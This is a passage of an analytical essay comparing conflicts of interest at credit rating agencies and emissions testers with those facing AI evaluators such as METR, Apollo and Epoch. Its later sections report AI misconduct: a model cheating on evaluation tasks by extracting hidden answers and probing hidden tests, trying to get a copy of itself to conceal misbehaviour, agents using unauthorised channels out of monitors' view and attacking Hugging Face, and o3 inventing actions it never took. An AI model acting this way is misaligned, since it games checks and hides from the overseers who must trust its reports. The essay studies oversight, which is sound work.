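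The ratings also became less informative. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. These figures come from one of several statistical specifications and cover only S&P's ratings. Even so, the loss of information is more troubling than the small rise in average ratings. Investors could have adjusted for a uniform rise, but they could not recover information that the ratings no longer contained.

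Moody's and S&P had apparently become more lenient, and selection can't easily explain these results. The two agencies rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer couldn't remove an unfavourable rating by turning to Fitch. Companies did seem to seek out Fitch when Moody's and S&P had rated their bonds somewhat low, but that would make the two agencies' ratings look lower in industries where Fitch was strong, and they were higher.

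Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth did not follow booms in borrowing or profits. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, which suggests that it hadn't simply moved into ones where default was hard to foresee. They also got similar results when they predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares alone, which could not reflect later events. These checks make catering the most likely explanation but do not prove it.

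More competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that the arrival of a second rating agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative, and that competition also helped among stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and can soon see whether the short-term forecasts were right. Competition rewards raters for giving paying customers what they want, and bond issuers, who pay for their own ratings, want high ratings more than accurate ones.

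### AAA ratings before the financial crisis

The largest rating failures came in structured finance, where banks built complex securities out of loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or other debts that a bank divides into slices. Investors in the safest slice are paid first and those in the riskiest slice absorb the first losses, so a pool of mediocre debts can support a large slice with an AAA rating. Many CDOs contained securities based on American mortgages. From mid-2007 these CDOs began to suffer large losses, and the agencies downgraded many of them.

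*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using records from one of the three main rating agencies. A computer model calculated how much of each CDO could qualify for an AAA rating, and the agency's staff could then adjust the result. They adjusted it upwards in 84% of cases, and the AAA slice was on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

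The agency made the largest adjustments to CDOs for which its model produced the smallest AAA slices. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest slices, the model rated 42.6% of the CDO AAA, and the agency's staff added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the largest slices, they added almost nothing.

Adjusting a model's result can be proper, because the model may leave out something important, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. But these factors didn't explain the adjustments. If the staff had been adding useful knowledge, the CDOs they adjusted most should have done at least as well as the model's results suggested. Instead, those CDOs were downgraded more. The adjustments were therefore mistaken on average, though that alone doesn't show why the agency made them.

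*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a later study by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), gives more direct evidence about motive. It draws on the detailed assumptions that Moody's and S&P each used for the same 716 CDOs. The agencies often disagreed about the underlying debts. Their estimates of how likely the debts were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57.2%. Yet they nearly always gave the same slices of the CDOs AAA ratings.

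Moody's and S&P reached the same ratings partly because the stricter agency adjusted towards the more lenient one. When Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its result upwards by about 7%. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5%. The agency that was initially more worried about a CDO also tended to downgrade it more later, as if returning to its original view.

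Selection and catering also imply different outcomes for securities with two ratings. If agencies are honest and issuers hide bad ratings, a security with two published AAA ratings should be safer than one with a single rating, because the missing rating was probably bad. If agencies match each other's leniency, the second rating adds no reassurance. Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA slices with ratings from both agencies performed worse than those with only one, although investors had accepted lower interest on them because they valued the second opinion.

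*The Credit Rating Crisis*, however, reports that slices of CDOs built from asset-backed securities were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 if only one agency had rated them, which suggests selection. The findings may differ because of the samples or the dates, since many more downgrades came after that January. Catering also depends on at least the threat of selection, because an agency has no reason to match a lenient rival unless its customer can leave.

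Two former Moody's team leaders described this threat. Eric Kolchinsky told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he had once managed to refuse a particularly questionable CDO. The banker replaced Moody's with another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt testified that banks used the threat of dropping an agency as leverage in disputes. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a 2007 memo in which the chief executive of Moody's complained that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

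Issuers could also influence ratings by designing the product around the test. The banks that assembled CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so they could usually work out the rating before asking for it and change the mix of debts until the result was good enough. An AI developer that knows an evaluator's test questions could similarly train its model until it just passes.

In the agencies' defense, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) reasonably points out that higher-rated securities still defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. It concludes that having issuers pay for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. But agencies can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too highly. An investor who bought an AAA slice because the rules required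 a very safe asset also needed the risk of default to be as low as the rating implied.

### Lenient emissions tests

Bond investors choose to rely on ratings and can lose money if the ratings are wrong. A car that wrongly passes an emissions test harms people who had no part in the transaction, and its driver has almost no reason to want an accurate result. The driver's position is closer to that of an AI developer whose model would endanger strangers.

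Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed a higher share of vehicles. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The researchers argue that stations are especially likely to compete by being lenient where rules restrict competition on price.

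Emissions testing should be protected from this problem because a machine measures the exhaust, the government sets the limit, and passing a car that should fail is illegal. The more lenient results in competitive areas suggest that these protections weren't enough. As with Fitch's expansion, competition didn't vary at random, so the link between competition and leniency might partly reflect other differences between the areas. But the stations' loss of customers whose cars failed is direct evidence of the pressure the researchers describe.

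Drivers can benefit from selection too. A car near the limit may fail one honest test and pass the next because of ordinary measurement variation. If the car has a 20% chance of passing each test, a driver who tries up to three stations has a 49% chance of getting a certificate. But selection alone wouldn't make stations with more neighbours more lenient, so the pattern suggests catering as well.

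### When reputation worked

The usual reply to these concerns is that an evaluator known for leniency will soon be unable to sell its evaluations. Rating agencies have long made this argument about themselves. Becker and Milbourn quote a former executive vice-president of Moody's who said in 1995 that the agency's track record was its "bread and butter". Their own results suggest that the argument was partly true. They cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Fitch was only beginning to gain ground in many industries at that time.

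The argument that reputation keeps rating agencies honest suited corporate bonds. Companies published accounts that outsiders could check, so investors had some chance of noticing a bad rating. Moody's and S&P had thousands of customers, so losing one would do them little harm. They also expected to earn high profits for decades, as long as investors kept trusting them. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best with modest competition, because an agency that expects smaller future profits has less reason to protect its good name.

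Reputation protected investors much less in structured finance. The products were new and complicated, and outsiders lacked the data to rate them independently. Defaults were rare during the housing boom, so leniency stayed hidden. A few banks also brought most of the business. Bolton and colleagues report that 12 banks accounted for 80% of the deals in a sample of subprime mortgage securities examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. A strict agency could lose a great deal that same year, while the damage from leniency might come much later and would also affect its rivals.

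Even for corporate bonds, reputation is a slow check on rating agencies. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures. Because some bonds with good ratings will default anyway, investors need many cases to tell whether an agency is lenient or just unlucky.

### The proposal to assign rating agencies

After the crisis, some American politicians wanted to stop issuers from choosing their own rating agencies. In 2010, the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned an agency to give each structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the agency.

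Having a board assign the rating agency would weaken both mechanisms. An issuer couldn't collect several opinions and publish the best, and an agency couldn't attract more of this work by being lenient. The board could also send more work to agencies with better records, which would make accuracy profitable. But issuers might still buy additional ratings elsewhere, and investors would have to decide how much weight to give them.

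The plan had several difficulties. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work might become careless, the same objection that Bolton and colleagues raise against paying in advance. The board would therefore need to measure the accuracy of ratings, even though defaults take years to appear. Agencies and banks would lobby its members. Investors might also treat a rating as a government guarantee because an official board had chosen the agency.

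Congress left the requirement out of the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and told the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC reported in December 2012, and the following year Griffin and colleagues noted that some observers expected little reform to result. The SEC has not introduced an assignment system, so there is no evidence from credit ratings of how well assignment works. Researchers have, however, tested random assignment of pollution auditors in India.

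### How far AI evaluators resemble rating agencies

Few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities, so a developer has fewer evaluators to choose from than a driver has emissions stations. Fitch's expansion suggests that this smaller choice should reduce the pressure to be lenient. But evaluators also have few developers to choose from. Moody's could lose one of its thousands of corporate borrowers with little effect, while an evaluator that loses access to one leading developer may lose a large part of what it studies. In that respect, the evaluator is more like a rating agency that relied on a dozen banks for most of its structured-finance business.

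Many AI evaluators take no money from the developers they examine, but they can still have a conflict of interest through access dependence, the need to stay on good terms with a developer to be let in again. In terms of Bolton and colleagues' model, the evaluator weighs the value of its next invitation against the expected damage to its reputation. That damage may be severe for a non-profit whose donors and staff care mainly about its credibility, so it has a stronger reason to resist pressure to be lenient than a firm that depends on repeat business. It may still soften a sentence or drop a minor criticism to preserve the relationship.

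Selection could have a larger effect in AI than in credit ratings, because AI test results depend heavily on the tester, as Glazunov and Brand showed when they reran Meta's hacking tests. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could pick an honest evaluator that was less skilled at elicitation, or give a skilled one too little time. It wouldn't need a biased evaluator, or even several results to choose from.

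The best-of-several calculation assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, but tests of dangerous capabilities usually underestimate what a model can do. If three evaluators test a model for the same ability and report different scores, the highest is often the best guide, provided that the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts and other false successes. Averaging the three would understate the danger, and publishing only the lowest would understate it further. Evaluators often test different things, such as biology and hacking, and then the developer has less opportunity to select results because a good result from one can't replace a bad result from another.

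Outsiders can test AI models without an invitation once the models are on sale, much as Moody's and S&P rate corporate bonds whose issuers haven't paid them. A lenient evaluator may therefore be contradicted within weeks, much sooner than an agency that rates a 20-year bond. But outsiders generally can't test a model before its release, and they rarely get the version without safeguards. For those tests, the developer can prevent an independent evaluation by withholding access, much as a bank selling a CDO can prevent an independent rating by withholding information. An alarming ability may also never lead to visible harm, so nothing may expose a bad evaluation the way a default exposes a bad rating.

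Readers of AI evaluations vary in expertise as much as investors do. Some researchers can see when a test was too weak, but most customers, journalists and legislators have to trust a summary. Publishing the methods helps these readers only if an expert checks the methods and explains any flaws.

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has dropped a strict evaluator for a more lenient one. The nearest equivalents in this section come from finance, such as Kolchinsky's account of the banker who replaced Moody's. OpenAI's agreement with METR in November 2026 is modest evidence to the contrary, since METR had already examined the company's records of the Hugging Face attack.

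The lack of a known case offers limited reassurance. Kolchinsky's story became public because an official inquiry questioned him after a financial disaster, and AI evaluation has had no comparable inquiry. Developers negotiate access privately, so outsiders would be unlikely to learn of an evaluator that asked for too much and never got a contract. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, describing the same problem in 2008. He acknowledged that a lot of ratings shopping went on and said the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

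## Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators have no standard funding model, unlike rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate. Some rely on donations and refuse developers' money, some charge developers a fee, and some have raised money from venture capitalists. Even an evaluator that accepts no payment from developers may depend on them for free use of their models, or on a donor who owns part of the company being tested.

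### Donations and free model use

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office.

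METR's budget has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled this to get an annual figure of $142 million, which is misleading because the commitments may cover several years.

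METR has also become stricter about its donors. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR was refusing money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* METR added that it was usually stricter than this in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by a frontier developer's employee or at an employee's direction.

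METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for much of the public model access it uses, and developers would then have one less favour to withdraw. But unreleased models aren't for sale, so METR would still need a developer's goodwill to test one.

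FAR.AI, a non-profit, accepts money from for-profit AI developers but limits it to 10% of its annual revenue, under the policy in its *We are committed to transparency*. It could therefore lose all of them as customers and still pay most of its staff. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, but it signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. It promises never to give up its right to comment on public models.

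Transluce, also a non-profit, is trying to earn more of its income. Its donation appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, set a target of $11 million for the year and put earned revenue at about 20% of Transluce's funding. Transluce hopes to turn that revenue into a sustainable business and use donations to support public-interest work when commercial incentives conflict with it. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used Docent, its software for analysing how AI agents behave.

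An evaluator has a reason to please developers who use its tools, but Transluce has published unwelcome findings. It tested OpenAI's o3 before release and reported that the model persistently made up actions it had supposedly taken for users.

An evaluator's contract terms can matter as much as its income. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the biosafety non-profit SecureBio conducts narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish the results. Readers therefore can't count on seeing a result that Anthropic dislikes.

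### Fees and venture capital

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people in charge of them, began in 2023 as a project of the charity Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy granted it $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*). In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The venture firm 50Y led its first round of investment.

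Apollo Research normally asks its clients to pay a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

Apollo therefore gets its fee whatever it finds, unlike the rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model. It may still want the next contract, and its new product arm adds to that incentive. Apollo plans to sell tools for monitoring AI agents and is giving priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so it could end up evaluating a developer that also buys its software. Accounting firms had a similar conflict when they sold consulting to companies they audited.

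To protect its mission, Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for directors independent of the company and its funders. The board had three seats in January, so only one was reserved. The director in that seat could object, but the other two could outvote them.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a more conventional business. It tests models' hacking abilities for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, so it benefits when OpenAI does well. Irregular's investors also expect it to grow, and there are only a handful of frontier model developers it can sell to.

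Evaluators have a reasonable case for charging developers. If a charity tests a developer's model for free, its donors are subsidising a wealthy company, and FAR.AI and Apollo both want developers to cover the cost of testing. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

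### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper, posted the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

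Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know about the funding. In January 2025, a LessWrong user called meemi complained that Epoch had not told the contributors. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then reported that six major contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's privileged access to the benchmark. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

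Epoch admitted the mistake. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors, though not systematically, that an AI company was paying, but it had not named the company. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

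That promise still allowed OpenAI to use the problems in ways its competitors couldn't. Without training on any of them, it could have used them to choose between versions of a model or to find out which kinds of mathematics it needed to work on.

Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model does much worse on those than on the other 250, the developer may have trained on the answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets. The standard error of the gap between its two scores is

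√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) = 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points, so a gap would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The holdout could expose heavy training on the solutions, but probably not a modest advantage.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This wasn't evidence that OpenAI had cheated, though it looked bad. The released version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and the December result used much more computing power. Epoch had also used a newer set of problems. Any advantage from having seen the solutions would probably have helped the released model too.

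Epoch now publishes much more about its income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as paying for the development of FrontierMath and, in 2026, for an audit of its data and a tool for checking solutions to open problems. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also paid for work. Epoch says it is committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence when choosing partners. If Epoch had disclosed such agreements in 2024, the mathematicians could have made an informed decision about whether to help.

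### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, and developers also want high scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Developers usually have an incentive to score low on tests for dangerous capabilities, but they can use privileged access or selective publication to move a score in either direction.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, it should win about

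1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of their contests, which is 64% for a 100-point lead.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To show how much luck could matter, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap corresponds to winning about 52% of contests instead of half. That is a trivial difference in quality, but it moves a model several places up a crowded table. A company that enters many versions and publishes the best can benefit from this luck, as an issuer does when it picks the best of several ratings.

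The researchers also found that some companies received far more data from the site than others. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

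LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that several of the paper's numbers were wrong. It also noted that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge instead of human voters. Its best argument was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases and keeps collecting votes on that model afterwards, so any luck in the early score matters less over time.

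New votes correct for luck if there are enough of them, but a developer can gain a lot of publicity in the first days after a launch, before many arrive. A company that tests 27 versions may also pick one that people really prefer, which is ordinary product development. But new votes can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please Arena's visitors, because those visitors cast the votes.

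Meta had already shown how a developer could take advantage of the leaderboard. In April 2025 it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The score was for an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

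Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Critics could call this a conflict of interest because it gave the researchers a reason to look for unfairness, although it doesn't change the number of versions Meta tested.

After the dispute, LMArena agreed to change how it chose models for contests, but it argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could check them. It also became a business, raising $100 million in May 2025. It began selling evaluations to AI developers that September and was valued at $1.7 billion by January 2026. Its most important customers now include companies that it ranks in public, an arrangement close to that in credit ratings, where the companies being rated pay the rating agency.

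### Moving between developers and evaluators

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a company that builds one. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros* reports that her staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from evaluators to developers. Of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, Mikita Balesni had come from Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak from the UK's AI Security Institute.

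An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left to work for a company they had rated tended to give it more favourable ratings shortly before they moved. But ambition can also make people stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show their skill.

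The prospect of a job at a developer could make AI evaluators either tougher or more lenient. A developer might want to hire the person who found its worst flaw, but might be less keen on someone who had embarrassed it in the press. The temptation to move is considerable. Barnes describes METR as competing with developers for the same people and says developers' rapidly rising pay constrains its recruiting.

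Former employees may also still own shares in the company they left. Apollo's recusal rule bars employees with a financial interest in OpenAI from working on evaluations of it, but the rule doesn't cover friendships or grudges. The first independent director on Apollo's board is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. Few people would suspect him of protecting OpenAI, but the company might doubt that he would judge it generously.

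### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Several of the largest funders of AI safety work have links to Anthropic. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, announced in 2021. The other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. All three have also funded philanthropy that supports AI evaluators or researchers.

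Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Transformer, which reported on his role, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder too.

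Epoch relies heavily on this money. Its list of donations includes about $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026. Coefficient's total is about 96% of the donated money for which the list gives an amount, although the list omits gifts under $70,000 and the figure excludes paid contracts. Tallinn gave Epoch another $600,000. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a modest financial interest in the industry's success whoever its donors are.

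METR's links are less direct. Its published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt and his wife founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. The list doesn't name Coefficient or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others".

In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged in a widely read post that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund METR, which then gave Anthropic curiously positive reviews. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he got no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient.

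A chain of donations is not enough to support Bass's theory, because it would give an evaluator little financial reason to soften a report. According to Protos, Forbes estimated that the foundation's stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the May valuation of $965 billion. If a harsh evaluation cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose up to $77 million. Epoch has received roughly 1% of the more than $5 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna have given away, so its share of the loss would be less than $1 million, spread over many years.

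An evaluator that gets nearly all its donations from one funder could close if that funder withdrew, so it may hesitate to publish something that would offend the funder's friends. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case about AI safety groups in general. It argues that funding has captured a group once it weakens the group's capacity to reach conclusions that threaten the funder, even if the group has never had to reach one. The warning is sensible, but by this standard nearly every organisation with a large donor is at least partly captured. The number of independent funders and how easily the organisation could survive without the largest are better measures of how serious the problem is.

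The sums may soon be much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Hundreds of employees could also become major donors. Karnofsky has acknowledged that they could be an important source of money for the kinds of non-profits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company.

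A ban like METR's stops an Anthropic employee from donating directly to METR, but it may not stop her from giving to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. A rule about employees also doesn't necessarily cover someone who has left the company and kept her shares. The prospect of donations might affect even an organisation that has received none, because a charity that expects many donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason not to antagonise them.

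### Too hostile or too friendly?

Some critics think evaluators are committed to finding danger. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI, and many of its staff and donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern. An organisation that exists to warn about catastrophe may attract more money when its findings are alarming. Belief could also bias its work without dishonesty. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments, taking a side biased both the buyers' and the sellers' advisers in the same way.

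David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, complains that METR is too close to people and investors connected with Anthropic. If he is right, METR might be lenient towards Anthropic and harsh towards its rivals, and rules based on METR's work could then help Anthropic compete.

METR's record offers some evidence against both charges. In a randomised trial in 2025, it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. An organisation trying to make AI look powerful is unlikely to have wanted that result. METR also lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4 after reviewers found that the model had cheated. As for favouritism, its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI,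 which METR published in October, also found several. Two exercises can't rule out a subtler bias, especially in written judgements about whether a risk is acceptable.

Other critics think evaluators are too useful to the industry. A developer can mention an outside review in its system card, and customers may take this to mean that someone has approved the model. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is hard to assess because grant-makers have many reasons to reject an application. But donors who work in AI will probably prefer organisations that make development safer to ones that want to stop it, and over time this could determine which critics can afford staff.

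METR has tried to limit how much reassurance people take from its work. When it clarified its role early on, METR described its tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and said it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators should have. In January 2025 it argued that testing models before release, its best-known activity, was not an adequate way to manage the risks, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Few firms that sell reassurance would tell customers this. Still, many people may read a system card without ever reading METR's caveats.

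Chris Painter, METR's president, says METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". That describes its purpose more than any control the public has over it, since the public can't replace METR's leaders or cut its budget. Its donors, however, can stop funding it, and developers can stop giving it access.

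## METR's work at OpenAI in summer 2026

METR takes no fee from the developers it examines, but it needs their permission to test a model before release or read internal records. With OpenAI's permission, METR evaluated a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, and in July and August it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR publicly described the terms of both engagements, so outsiders can see what an evaluator accepts in return for access even without a fee.

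### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5's horizon in 2025 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, though the model itself might finish such a task in minutes.

To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. If a person needs *t* hours for a task, a typical curve puts the model's chance of success at

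1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended on how it scored those attempts. The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes that *b* is 1.

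| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | At least 87% |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if testers discard the three cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. On these tasks alone, its 50% time horizon is below 16 hours by the first method and above it by the other two.

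METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work, because a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it could have written the program. But it might have been able to, so the method may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes treats skill at exploiting a test as skill at software engineering, although skill at exploiting tests can be dangerous too.

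The standard method also gave the figure that would cause OpenAI the least trouble under its own safety framework. METR adopted the method before this evaluation and published all three figures, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism. It said none of the figures was a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It had no reliable figure of its own, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

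METR also depended on OpenAI for its view of the company's monitoring. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But METR could count only the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July still didn't know about them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR had warned that an ordinary test before release couldn't show whether models were learning to evade the monitoring, because checking this would require deep access to internal systems.

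### OpenAI's right to block publication

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR said it had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information. It also said the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, takeaways or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

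OpenAI has set similar terms for other assessors. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. Assessors must submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and the confidential material includes anything they create or discover by using a non-public model, meaning one that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. OpenAI therefore has the most control before a launch, when a public warning could still affect the decision to release the model.

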